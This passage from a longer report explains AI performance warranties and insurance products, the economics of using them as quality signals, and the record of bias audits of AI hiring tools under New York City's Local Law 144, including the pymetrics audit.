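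Munich Re also sells its guarantees through Mosaic, a specialist insurer based in Bermuda. Their joint product, launched in February 2026, offers up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars of cover, according to Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*. The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* describes its triggers as "parametric-style", meaning that the policy pays automatically when a measured figure crosses a set threshold. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told the newspaper that the threshold depends on the model and on the vendor's guarantee to its customer.

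The second type of aiSure cover lets a buyer insure itself without relying on the vendor's promise. Munich Re gives the example of a bank that wants to use an AI model instead of people to value properties for mortgages. The bank worries about losing the professional indemnity insurance that protected it against overvaluations when people did the work. A hospital could ask for similar cover for its billing. It would pay the premium, but it would receive any payout directly and could choose a metric that suits its own charts.

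These products are hard to compare from public information. For example, MKIII sells software that predicts loan defaults to credit unions (lenders owned by their members). In August 2025, Munich Re's *Case Study* reported that aiSure covered the losses MKIII incurs from inaccurate predictions. In November, Armilla announced a warranty on the same model that compensates for "verified losses" if accuracy falls below a verified threshold. That goes further than the 2024 fee refund. But neither company published the threshold or the cap, so a credit union can't tell from the announcements how much of a bad loan it would get back, or whether the two covers overlap.

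### AIUC-1 and insurance for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US startup, ties insurance to its own standard for AI agents. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025). Neely (2026) reported in September 2026 that the company had raised $40 million. The commentary, *AIUC $40m*, cites an interview with co-founder Rune Kvist.

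The standard, AIUC-1, has about 50 requirements. InsurTech Analyst's *InsurTech startup AIUC launches with $15m seed funding* compares it to SOC 2, a common type of audit report on how technology companies protect customers' data, and says AIUC-1 draws on the NIST framework, among other sources.

AIUC has agents tested against the standard before customers deploy them, and the results determine the price and availability of insurance. According to Insurance Journal (2025), safer agents get better terms, and the insurance covers vendors "and their customers". A customer should check whether it is an insured party with a right to claim, or might only benefit if the vendor has money to pay.

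In February 2026, AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. The policy covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leaks, and traditional insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The title overstates how new the policy was, since Munich Re had been insuring AI models for eight years and Armilla's policy already covered agents.

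Fee refunds look especially inadequate for AI agents. Neely describes AIUC's premise as the possibility that a $20 coding agent could cause $200 million of damage. A $20 refund would be far too small for such a loss, as would most of the limits that insurers now advertise.

| Design | Who receives the money | What triggers payment | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla warranty, 2024 sample | The buyer | A missed metric, after the vendor has had time to fix it | One year's fee |
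| Armilla liability policy | The vendor or other insured company, for claims against it | A claim arising from AI underperformance | $5 million per model, $25 million in total |
| aiSure for vendors | The vendor, to compensate its customers | A missed guarantee | 15 million through Mosaic |
| aiSure for users | The company using the AI | Losses from the AI's errors | Set for each policy |
| AIUC | The vendor, and possibly its customers | Failure of an agent | None published |

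### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Demand for these products has grown partly because insurers are excluding AI-related losses from companies' existing policies. Most older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover a loss it causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and many now want to end it.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability policies. The exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, an analysis by the US law firm Fenwick. It is an endorsement, an extra clause that applies only if the insurer attaches it to the policy.

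This exclusion would probably make little difference to the hospital with miscoded charts, because lost billing revenue is neither an injury nor property damage. It matters more when a medical chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice.

Other exclusions are broader. Fenwick describes "absolute" AI exclusions, some of which could apply to any use of AI, in policies that cover directors and employers. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, reports that AIG and WR Berkley sought regulators' approval for broad exclusions, some of which would apply to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company with such an exclusion in its employment liability insurance might have no cover if a rejected applicant sued over a hiring tool the company had bought.

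It is unclear how many companies have lost cover. Armilla writes that most AI exclusions are not yet in force, even though it gains from alarm about them. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies, and that most brokers' clients hadn't checked their policies.

Even without an exclusion, a company may not know which policy applies. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that their report says each loss involves different policies but doesn't specify which. Fenwick adds that which policy applies often depends on how the person suing words the claim.

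Some insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover to their policies. CFC did so in its intellectual property policy in September 2026, after a similar move by Beazley, according to *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026). *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Cowbell launched a separate policy on AI agents for small and medium-sized firms in November. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor its customers' agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026).

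A policy that explicitly covers AI is easier to rely on than one that doesn't mention it, but its cover can also be narrower. Fenwick warns that a policy that lists particular AI risks may protect a company only against those. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* suggests asking brokers whether the policy defines how to decide if AI caused a loss, or whether the insurer decides when the claim arrives.

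### When does a guarantee become insurance?

In the United States, a company generally needs a licence to sell insurance but not to guarantee its own products. AI performance guarantees fall somewhere between insurance and product guarantees. *A Regulatory Assessment of AI Performance Guarantees* (Selarnick and Hoffnagle, 2025), by two lawyers at Holland & Knight, describes the area as a legal grey zone with little precedent.

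Some states define insurance very broadly. West Virginia defines it as a contract to indemnify someone or "to pay a specified amount upon determinable contingencies". The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals (2015) found that definition unambiguous in a dispute over a product for car buyers. Read literally, the definition would include a promise to pay $200,000 if accuracy falls below 92%.

Courts in several states look beyond the definition of insurance to the contract's "principal object and purpose". According to Selarnick and Hoffnagle, a guarantee is less likely to count as insurance if it is incidental to the company's main business and covers risks the company can control. A vendor that guarantees the accuracy of its own software has a good argument that the guarantee isn't insurance, because it built the software and can fix it. The argument is weaker for an outside firm that guarantees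 someone else's software. This might explain why Armilla warrants only its own verification services in the 2024 sample, though the document gives no reason.

The two lawyers advise companies to keep the payout close to the product's price, exclude events outside the company's control, include the guarantee's cost in that price and avoid marketing the guarantee as a major new offering. These steps reduce the vendor's legal risk, but the low cap and the exclusions make the guarantee less valuable to buyers. Vendors may therefore limit the payout to roughly the product's price as much because of the law as because of the insurer's caution. A buyer that wants compensation for a $2 million loss will probably need a guarantee backed by a licensed insurer's policy.

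The 2024 sample doesn't follow all of this advice. It includes a separate premium and uses the terms "named insured" and "policy period", so it looks a lot like insurance. That is fine if a licensed insurer issues the contract, so the buyer should ask which company issues it and in which states that company is licensed.

### The record of claims

Neither Armilla's product pages nor Munich Re's answers to common questions give figures for claims received, refused or paid. Armilla labels its liability scenarios illustrative, and the warranty customers it quotes are vendors, not buyers who have filed a claim.

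Figures are lacking partly because the market is young. Armilla told Thaler (2025), in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, that it didn't need years of claims data because it could examine a model and project its probability of failure. That may be a reasonable way to set a first price, but it can't show how Armilla interprets its exclusions, how long vendors get to fix a fault, or how often a dispute over test data ends in a refused claim.

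Munich Re has had since 2018 to build a record. A buyer negotiating a large contract could ask either company how many guarantees it has issued, how many claims it has received and paid, and how long payment took. The buyer could also ask to speak to a customer that has made a claim.

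## Does an insurer's backing show that a product is good?

An insurer's backing is good evidence of quality if the insurer would lose a lot of money on a bad product and has examined the product well enough to spot one. With many AI warranties, a buyer can't be sure of either, because the payouts are small and the insurers publish little about how they choose products.

The argument for trusting insurers is still serious. An insurer that pays when coding software falls short has reason to test the software first, charge more for a weak product and refuse the worst. An assessor that issues a badge usually loses much less when the product fails. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that assurance firms' financial stakes don't match the risks they assess, whereas insurers pay for their own mistakes. The lead author works for the insurer AIUC, though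 the contributors also include academics and AI lab staff.

Insurers have made other technologies safer. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fire hazards from electrical equipment, and its mark became a test of whether equipment was insurable. In the United States, malpractice insurers and anaesthesiologists pooled confidential claims to find out what was harming patients. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. Between the 1970s and the 1990s the death rate among patients fell by 90%, to about 1 in 100,000, and Trout and colleagues credit the programme with much of the improvement. Both efforts relied on insurers sharing what they learned, which AI insurers have barely begun to do.

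### Lemons and signals

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what can happen when sellers know more than buyers. The dealer knows which cars are "lemons" that will soon break down, but the customer doesn't. Suppose half the coding software on sale is bad, and hospitals would pay $200,000 a year for a good product and $60,000 for a bad one. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $130,000. If makers of good software need $150,000 per customer to cover their costs, they leave the market. Only bad software is then left, and hospitals pay $60,000 for it.

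A warranty can prevent this because it costs the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one. Woods and Moore (2020), in *Cyber warranties*, contrast it with certification, which costs a vendor a lot up front however well the product works, while a warranty costs the vendor money only when the product fails. Economists call such an offer a signal, and buyers can trust it if bad sellers would lose money by copying it.

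Suppose a good product has a 2% chance of failing during the warranty and a bad one has a 20% chance. A promise to pay W on failure then costs their sellers 0.02W and 0.20W on average. If looking good is worth G to a seller, the warranty separates the two only when:

0.02W < G < 0.20W

The table shows what happens if G is $100,000.

| Payout (W) | Expected cost to good seller | Expected cost to bad seller | Who offers the warranty |
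|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 | Both |
| $600,000 | $12,000 | $120,000 | Only the good seller |
| $6,000,000 | $120,000 | $1,200,000 | Neither |

The $200,000 payout in the first row equals the hospital's annual fee, which is the cap in the 2024 sample of Armilla's terms. With that payout, the bad seller gains $100,000 and expects to pay out $40,000, leaving it $60,000 ahead. The payout has to exceed $500,000, two and a half times the fee, to deter the seller.

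A promise to refund the fee if the product fails is generally a weak signal of quality for software. It deters a seller of bad software only if the fee multiplied by the chance of failure is larger than the profit from the sale. Once a company has written its software, supplying one more customer costs little, so most of the fee may be profit. In that case, the product would have to fail most of the time before the seller could expect to lose money on the sale.

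With insurance, the seller pays a premium instead of the payout. Suppose the payout is $600,000, half the sellers are bad, and the insurer can't tell which. To break even, it charges every seller 11% of the payout, or $66,000. Good and bad sellers both still gain from offering the warranty, so offering one no longer signals a good product. Good sellers also pay more than five times their own expected payout, so they may drop the insurance and leave the insurer with the bad products, a problem called adverse selection.

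If the insurer instead tests the products and charges $12,000 to insure the good one and $120,000 to insure the bad one, the bad product's seller drops out. Refusing to insure the bad product has the same effect. The buyer then relies on the insurer's judgement of the product rather than on the seller's willingness to back it.

In the 2024 sample, premiums ranged only from 3% to 5% of the subscription. The highest rate is less than twice the lowest, but the bad product in this example is ten times as likely to fail as the good one. If those rates are typical, premiums do little to separate good products from bad, and a buyer has to hope that the insurer refuses to cover the bad ones.

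### What security warranties covered

The closest evidence comes from 15 warranties on cybersecurity products that Woods and Moore collected. Ten covered only the repair or replacement of a defective product. The other five covered some consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million. Four of those paid for costs such as notifying customers and hiring investigators, and one paid only ransoms. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or claims by third parties.

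The exclusions removed much of the remaining risk. A backup provider wouldn't pay for breaches that involved weak or stolen passwords. A monitoring firm paid only for attacks by "advanced persistent threats", skilled groups that stay hidden in a network, although simpler attacks are much more common and presumably easier to detect. A firm that reviewed source code covered only publicly known vulnerabilities. Woods and Moore thought this last exclusion reasonable because it spared the firm from paying for flaws nobody had yet discovered.

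Woods and Moore concluded that the warranties transferred too little risk to vendors to solve the lemons problem. But they also found that the warranties were useful apart from the payouts, because vendors had to write down what their products couldn't do. A vendor can advertise "complete protection", but its warranty has to specify which attacks it covers. Likewise, if a warranty on AI medical coding software excludes handwritten charts, a hospital learns something useful about the product even if it never makes a claim.

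*Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023), a follow-up, identified 14 security warranties that vendors had announced since 2014. The first refunded the fee and paid up to $250,000 of the costs of a breach, and some later ones paid up to $5 million. Woods also compared 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect computers and other devices. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of five, and the rest averaged 4.46.

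Woods, who worked for the cyber insurer Coalition, took this as support for the signalling theory, but the support is modest. Customers can't easily see how many attacks a product stops, and their ratings also reflect things like customer service. Only five products had warranties, so one or two popular ones could account for most of the difference, however many people rated them.

Warranties also spread slowly. Even among these products, those with a warranty received only 22.8% of the ratings, and Woods found no security warranties on software outside the security industry. If warranties gave good vendors a large advantage, more vendors would probably be offering them after nine years.

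### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Cyber insurance pays a company's losses from attacks and data breaches, so insurers have had reason to make their customers more secure. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), they largely failed. They relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up its safeguards. Most premiums depended on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved no money, as with the flat premium in the earlier example. Insurers knew of better assessments, but many avoided them for fear of annoying clients and losing business to competitors.

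Insurers also seem to have rarely checked whether customers kept their promises. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) found one known case of an insurer denying cover because a company had not followed the security practices in its contract. Insurers and customers may have settled other cases privately, but the study inferred that most insurers never audited.

Theoretical work is also discouraging. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) cites several models in which insurance makes networked systems less secure, even though each user's overall costs fall. It also cites one in which insurance improves security if users perceive the risks in a particular way. These are mathematical results and don't measure what happened to real companies.

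The record has improved in recent years. Replying to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some required safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make that safeguard standard. A required safeguard sets a useful minimum, but it doesn't show a buyer which of two insured vendors is better.

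### What AI insurers stand to lose

AI insurers have few past losses to learn from. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. None of the AI products had a published record of how its losses developed over time. A companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents found little relation between what insurers advertise and what goes wrong. Seven products offered cover for model drift, the gradual decline of a model as its data change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may still be common, since a slow decline in accuracy seldom makes the news, but insurers can't have priced it from public incidents.

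Trout, like Armilla, answers that insurers can test AI instead of waiting for losses. Early nuclear insurers had almost no data either, yet their estimate of one serious incident per 400 reactor-years was the right order of magnitude, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. Tests can reveal differences that a questionnaire would miss. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from comparable AI models, they got far more from some than from others, a difference Trout and colleagues attribute largely to the developers' safeguards.

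But nuclear insurers employed engineers and inspected plants because one accident could have caused them very large losses. A low cap on an AI warranty gives an insurer much less reason to investigate. Suppose one in ten products submitted to an insurer is bad, each bad product has a 20% chance of a claim that reaches the cap, and a $15,000 test would identify every bad product. With a $200,000 cap, refusing a bad product saves the insurer $40,000 in expected claims, or $4,000 per product tested, so the test isn't worth the money. With a $5 million cap, the test would save $100,000 per product tested, far more than its price.

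The test also becomes worthwhile if many customers use the same product. If ten hospitals each had a $200,000 warranty on the same software, one test would save the insurer $40,000 on average. The vendor may also pay for the test, as in the 2024 sample, though the assessor then earns its fee from the company whose product it is testing.

A vendor may take less care once it is insured, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose $10,000 of monitoring would cut the chance of a $200,000 payout from 10% to 2%. For a vendor that pays claims itself, the monitoring saves $16,000 in payouts on average, so it buys the monitoring. If an insurer pays the claims for a fixed premium, the monitoring saves the vendor nothing, and the vendor may skip it. The insurer can raise the premium after a claim or make the vendor pay part of the claim, but in this example the vendor's share would have to exceed $125,000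 to make the monitoring worthwhile.

The firm that chooses which products to insure may also not be the one that pays the claims. Leung and colleagues found that firms writing policies on other insurers' behalf dominate the market for AI cover. Armilla, a Lloyd's coverholder, is one of them. If a coverholder earned a 20% commission on a $10,000 premium, it would make $2,000 by accepting the bad product, while the insurers behind it would keep $8,000 and expect to pay $40,000 in claims.

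The backers can protect themselves by limiting which risks the coverholder accepts, tying its commission to profits or withdrawing their capital, so a coverholder that hopes to stay in business has good reason to be careful. But in a new market it can collect commissions for some time before anyone knows whether it accepted good risks. A buyer could ask whether the firm that approved the product also pays part of any claim.

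### When many products fail together

Insurers normally rely on losses being independent, so that many customers are unlikely to claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 AI products for $200,000 each, and each has a 5% chance of failing in a year. It expects five failures, costing $1 million. If the failures are independent, it will see more than ten in only about 1% of years. But if 40 of the products run on the same base model and an update breaks them all, the insurer owes $8 million, or eight years of expected claims.

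The example is plausible because three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Providers do offer several models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep another provider's model as a backup. Even so, Leung and colleagues regard this concentration as the only truly new problem for insurers among the threats they studied. They found no public product that covers such losses across many insured companies.

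Insurers have responded with low limits and exclusions for large failures at model providers. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions for now, because a single failure could otherwise overwhelm an insurer. The exclusions are sensible, but an insurer that won't pay for a base-model failure has little reason to check how a vendor would cope with one. A hospital should ask the vendor separately which model it would switch to if its current one failed, and whether anyone has tested the software on that model.

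### Can insurers regulate AI?

The broader debate is whether insurers could act as private regulators, using prices and conditions to make AI companies more careful. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can reduce harm where companies otherwise have too little reason to take care, as long as the insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout thinks this is most promising for catastrophes that harm outsiders, and recommends that AI developers cover such catastrophes by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

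Trout expects much less from insurers when a product harms its own buyers, because customers already punish bad sellers to some extent. One exception is that insurers, who have a financial reason to verify a product, can help good companies prove their quality through warranties and certificates. The case for insurers as regulators therefore offers a software buyer little beyond this signalling argument, which depends on large payouts and premiums that reflect risk.

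Trout also argues that even crude pricing can help, because premiums that rise with a company's size and use of AI discourage it from taking on too much risk. Such premiums could slow a reckless industry, but they wouldn't help a hospital choose between two vendors of the same size.

Schwarcz and Wolff warn that insurers may reduce their customers' legal liability without making anything safer. After a cyberattack, the lawyers an insurer supplies sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, in case the record helps someone sue. Trout agrees that this happens and adds that some lawyers have kept findings from the policyholder. An insured AI vendor could have the same reason to keep quiet after a failure, so a buyer's contract should give it the right to see the investigation report.

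The two sides disagree more about how much the market can improve than about its present state. Schwarcz and Wolff expect competition to keep insurers' checks light. Trout and colleagues also expect insurers to hoard data and compete on easy terms by default, but they think that shared incident records, common standards and repeated testing could prevent this. Both sides want governments to require more reporting of AI incidents. If they are right, buyers will have more reason to trust an insurer's approval once such records exist.

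### What a buyer can infer

A warranty's value as evidence of quality depends mostly on how many bad products the insurer refuses. Suppose half of all products are bad, and the insurer refuses 80% of those and 10% of the good ones. About 82% of the products it accepts are then good. If it refuses only 20% of the bad ones, about 53% are good, compared with 50% of products chosen at random. A buyer should therefore ask what share of applicants the insurer refuses and whether it tests products itself.

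An insurer's refusal is stronger evidence that a product is bad than the lack of a warranty, since many vendors never apply for one. In the first case above, about 89% of the refused products are bad. But real insurers can also refuse a product because it is too new to have a record, or because they already cover too many others on the same base model. Buyers rarely hear about refusals, so they should ask the vendor whether an insurer has refused to cover the product and why.

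The premium is informative if the buyer also knows the payout and the exclusions. A premium of $8,000 for a payout of $200,000 is 4%, so an insurer that hopes to at least break even expects to pay in no more than about 4% of cases. If the exclusions rule out three-quarters of failures, the product could fail in about 16% of cases at the same premium. Premiums are most useful for comparing two products that the same insurer covers on the same terms.

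A buyer can also ask the vendor to get a quote for a higher cap. In the earlier example, raising the payout from $200,000 to $1 million would increase the expected claims on the good product by $16,000 and on the bad one by $160,000. If the insurer tests the software again and offers the higher cap at about the same rate, the offer is better evidence of quality than the original warranty.

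## What happened when AI hiring tools were audited?

Hiring software has the longest public record of third-party audits of any AI product, largely because New York City has required them since July 2023. Researchers have collected the published audits, interviewed the auditors and, in one case, obtained the results of a vendor's tools on millions of real applications. They found few audits, and an employer would have learned little from many of them about its own use of the tool.

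### What New York requires

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. These duties fall on the employer, not the vendor, even though most employers rent their tools.

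The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

If a tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.75. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection process puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. They describe this test, called the four-fifths rule, as a rule of thumb.

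Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The law only makes companies publish figures. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that news outlets at first described it as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". The required figures cover only sex, race and combinations of the two, not age or disability.

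For tools that score candidates, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be a poor guide to the tool's effect when an employer uses a different cutoff. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 46% of that group and 54% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of all candidates, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is about 0.70.

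### Why so few audits appeared

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audits of their hiring tools, as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about their tools. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for warehouse or restaurant jobs.

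These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, some may have sent their notices by email, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is right. When they and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

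The legal definition makes it easy for employers to be exempt from the audit requirement. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each needs an audit. Another employer using the same tool doesn't need one if it gives the score 40% and a manager's rating 60%, and the score can't be used to overrule the manager.

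For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts on the law between July 2023 and January 2024. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Not every auditor with a published audit agreed to an interview, so the sample may overrepresent those with complaints. But the employers' replies to the Cornell team support the same conclusion.

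The narrow definition and the employer's freedom to interpret it are separate problems. Even if the city covered every hiring tool, it could still learn little if each employer decided in private whether it had one. The city could make those decisions checkable without widening the definition by requiring employers to register their tools and explain any exemption.

Auditors don't necessarily determine whether the law covers a hiring tool either. In *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144*, which Paramount posted on its website, BABL AI (2023) examined a model from the vendor pymetrics "as though" the law covered it, and declined to determine whether it did. That limit is reasonable because coverage depends on how each employer uses the model, but it leaves the decision with the employer.

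Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some employers also paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. They also said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below the four-fifths mark (an impact ratio of 0.8). Yet in the 13 distinct audit reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8.

Selective publication could produce this pattern. Suppose that 60 of 100 audited tools have poor results, and that employers publish 5% of the poor results and 40% of the good ones. The public would see three poor audits and 16 good ones, so 84% of published audits would look good although most tools did badly. The Cornell team couldn't prove that this had happened, but it learned of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer the researchers' questions, and it may have taken the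 report down because it had stopped using the tool.

An employer can have a financial reason not to publish a poor audit result. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at no more than $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit that relied on the published ratios could cost much more.

### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and, by November 2024, had found 116 in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

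The 53% conflicts less with the nine in 386 than it seems, because it is a share of audits, and a single audit may contain 25 or more ratios once the auditor has combined sex with race. If 3% of ratios were low and spread at random, about half of audits with 25 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, especially in small groups.

The data behind the ratios were often poor. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. For example, if a tool advanced 400 of 1,000 applicants known to be men and 360 of 1,000 known to be women, the women's ratio would be 0.90. But if the tool also rejected 500 applicants who didn't state their sex, and all of them were women, the women's rate would fall to 24% (360/1,500) and the ratio to 0.60.

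That is an extreme case, and Gerchick and colleagues used similar assumptions to show how much the missing data could matter. If all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, 28% could have been. These figures measure how many ratios the audits leave in doubt, not how many tools are biased.

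An auditor may use "test data" if an employer doesn't have enough real results. About 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit didn't measure how the tool scores real people. In another report, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

The law also lets auditors pool results from several employers and kinds of job. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Pooling can also hide large differences, as in this invented example:

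| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 (women) |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 (men) |
| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

Despite these gaps, some auditors and vendors drew sweeping conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything.

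Auditors sometimes had no choice but to work with such data. Those who spoke to Groves and colleagues said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The law requires the employer to obtain the audit, but it doesn't require the vendor, who often holds the records, to hand them over.

### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. But applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know exists. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints poorly and its checks on employers were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals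 increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had found one problem among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the department had missed. The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

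The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI tells employers to expect stricter enforcement, but it sells these audits and benefits if employers believe it. New York City also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how algorithmic and employment decision tools affect employees. Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but it wouldn't improve their data or set a minimum ratio.

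By contrast, Illinois's human rights law has, since January 2026, prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice of AI use, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### The pymetrics audit

Before New York's law took effect, two vendors volunteered for audits. One was pymetrics, which uses online games to measure applicants' traits, such as willingness to take risks. It trains a model for each employer to find applicants who play like the employer's best staff. The company said it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before use, and in 2020 it asked researchers at Northeastern University to check.

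The auditors had far better access than most auditors working under Local Law 144. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe reading pymetrics' source code and internal documents, examining records of seven models built for clients, and working with the full data for one of them. They also watched an employee build and release a model. They didn't tell the company beforehand which tests they would run.

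Northeastern University published the contract, which set a price of $104,465. The university received the money in three instalments, all before the auditors delivered their findings. pymetrics could see the results 30 days before publication and start fixing any problems, but the university kept editorial control. Several pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper, which states that they didn't write or alter the audit's methods or results and that the auditors alone wrote the original report.

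The audit addressed five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? It did, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups.
- Did the models use sex or race as an input? They didn't.
- Could a client get a biased model past the checks by supplying misleading data? The auditors tried and failed.
- Could an employee release a biased model? The software wouldn't have stopped one, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer made it unlikely.
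- Did the way pymetrics filled in missing data undermine its fairness test? Missing data were more common in some groups than in others, but this made no substantial difference to the result.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limits. They had agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule, and they didn't check combined groups such as Black women. They also didn't audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use, or examine whether the games predict job performance, which an employer would particularly want to know.

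That last omission was important because pymetrics tested new models on a reference group of past players, who may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. The auditors recognised this risk and considered the yearly checks a reasonable safeguard.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, later obtained the results of nearly 4.2 million applications that pymetrics models had screened for 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers analysed each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to those positions.

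The researchers counted a position as affected only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. About 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race, so the true number of affected positions could be higher. But adverse impact isn't proof of illegal discrimination, and the researchers couldn't measure how well the applicants would have done the jobs.

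These results don't contradict the 2021 audit. Some of the applications came before it, and pymetrics may later have replaced some of the models. The auditors had verified that the company ran its fairness test, not that the models would pass with each employer's real applicants. An employer that thought "passed" applied to its own hiring would have been relying on something nobody had checked. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published reassuring figures, but those figures pooled all the positions. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, didn't respond to a request for comment on the new study, according to Fortune (2026).

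Bommasani and colleagues also criticise New York's guidance because its worked example appears to merge data from different employers and positions. An audit that followed that example could report the 0.90 and miss every affected position.

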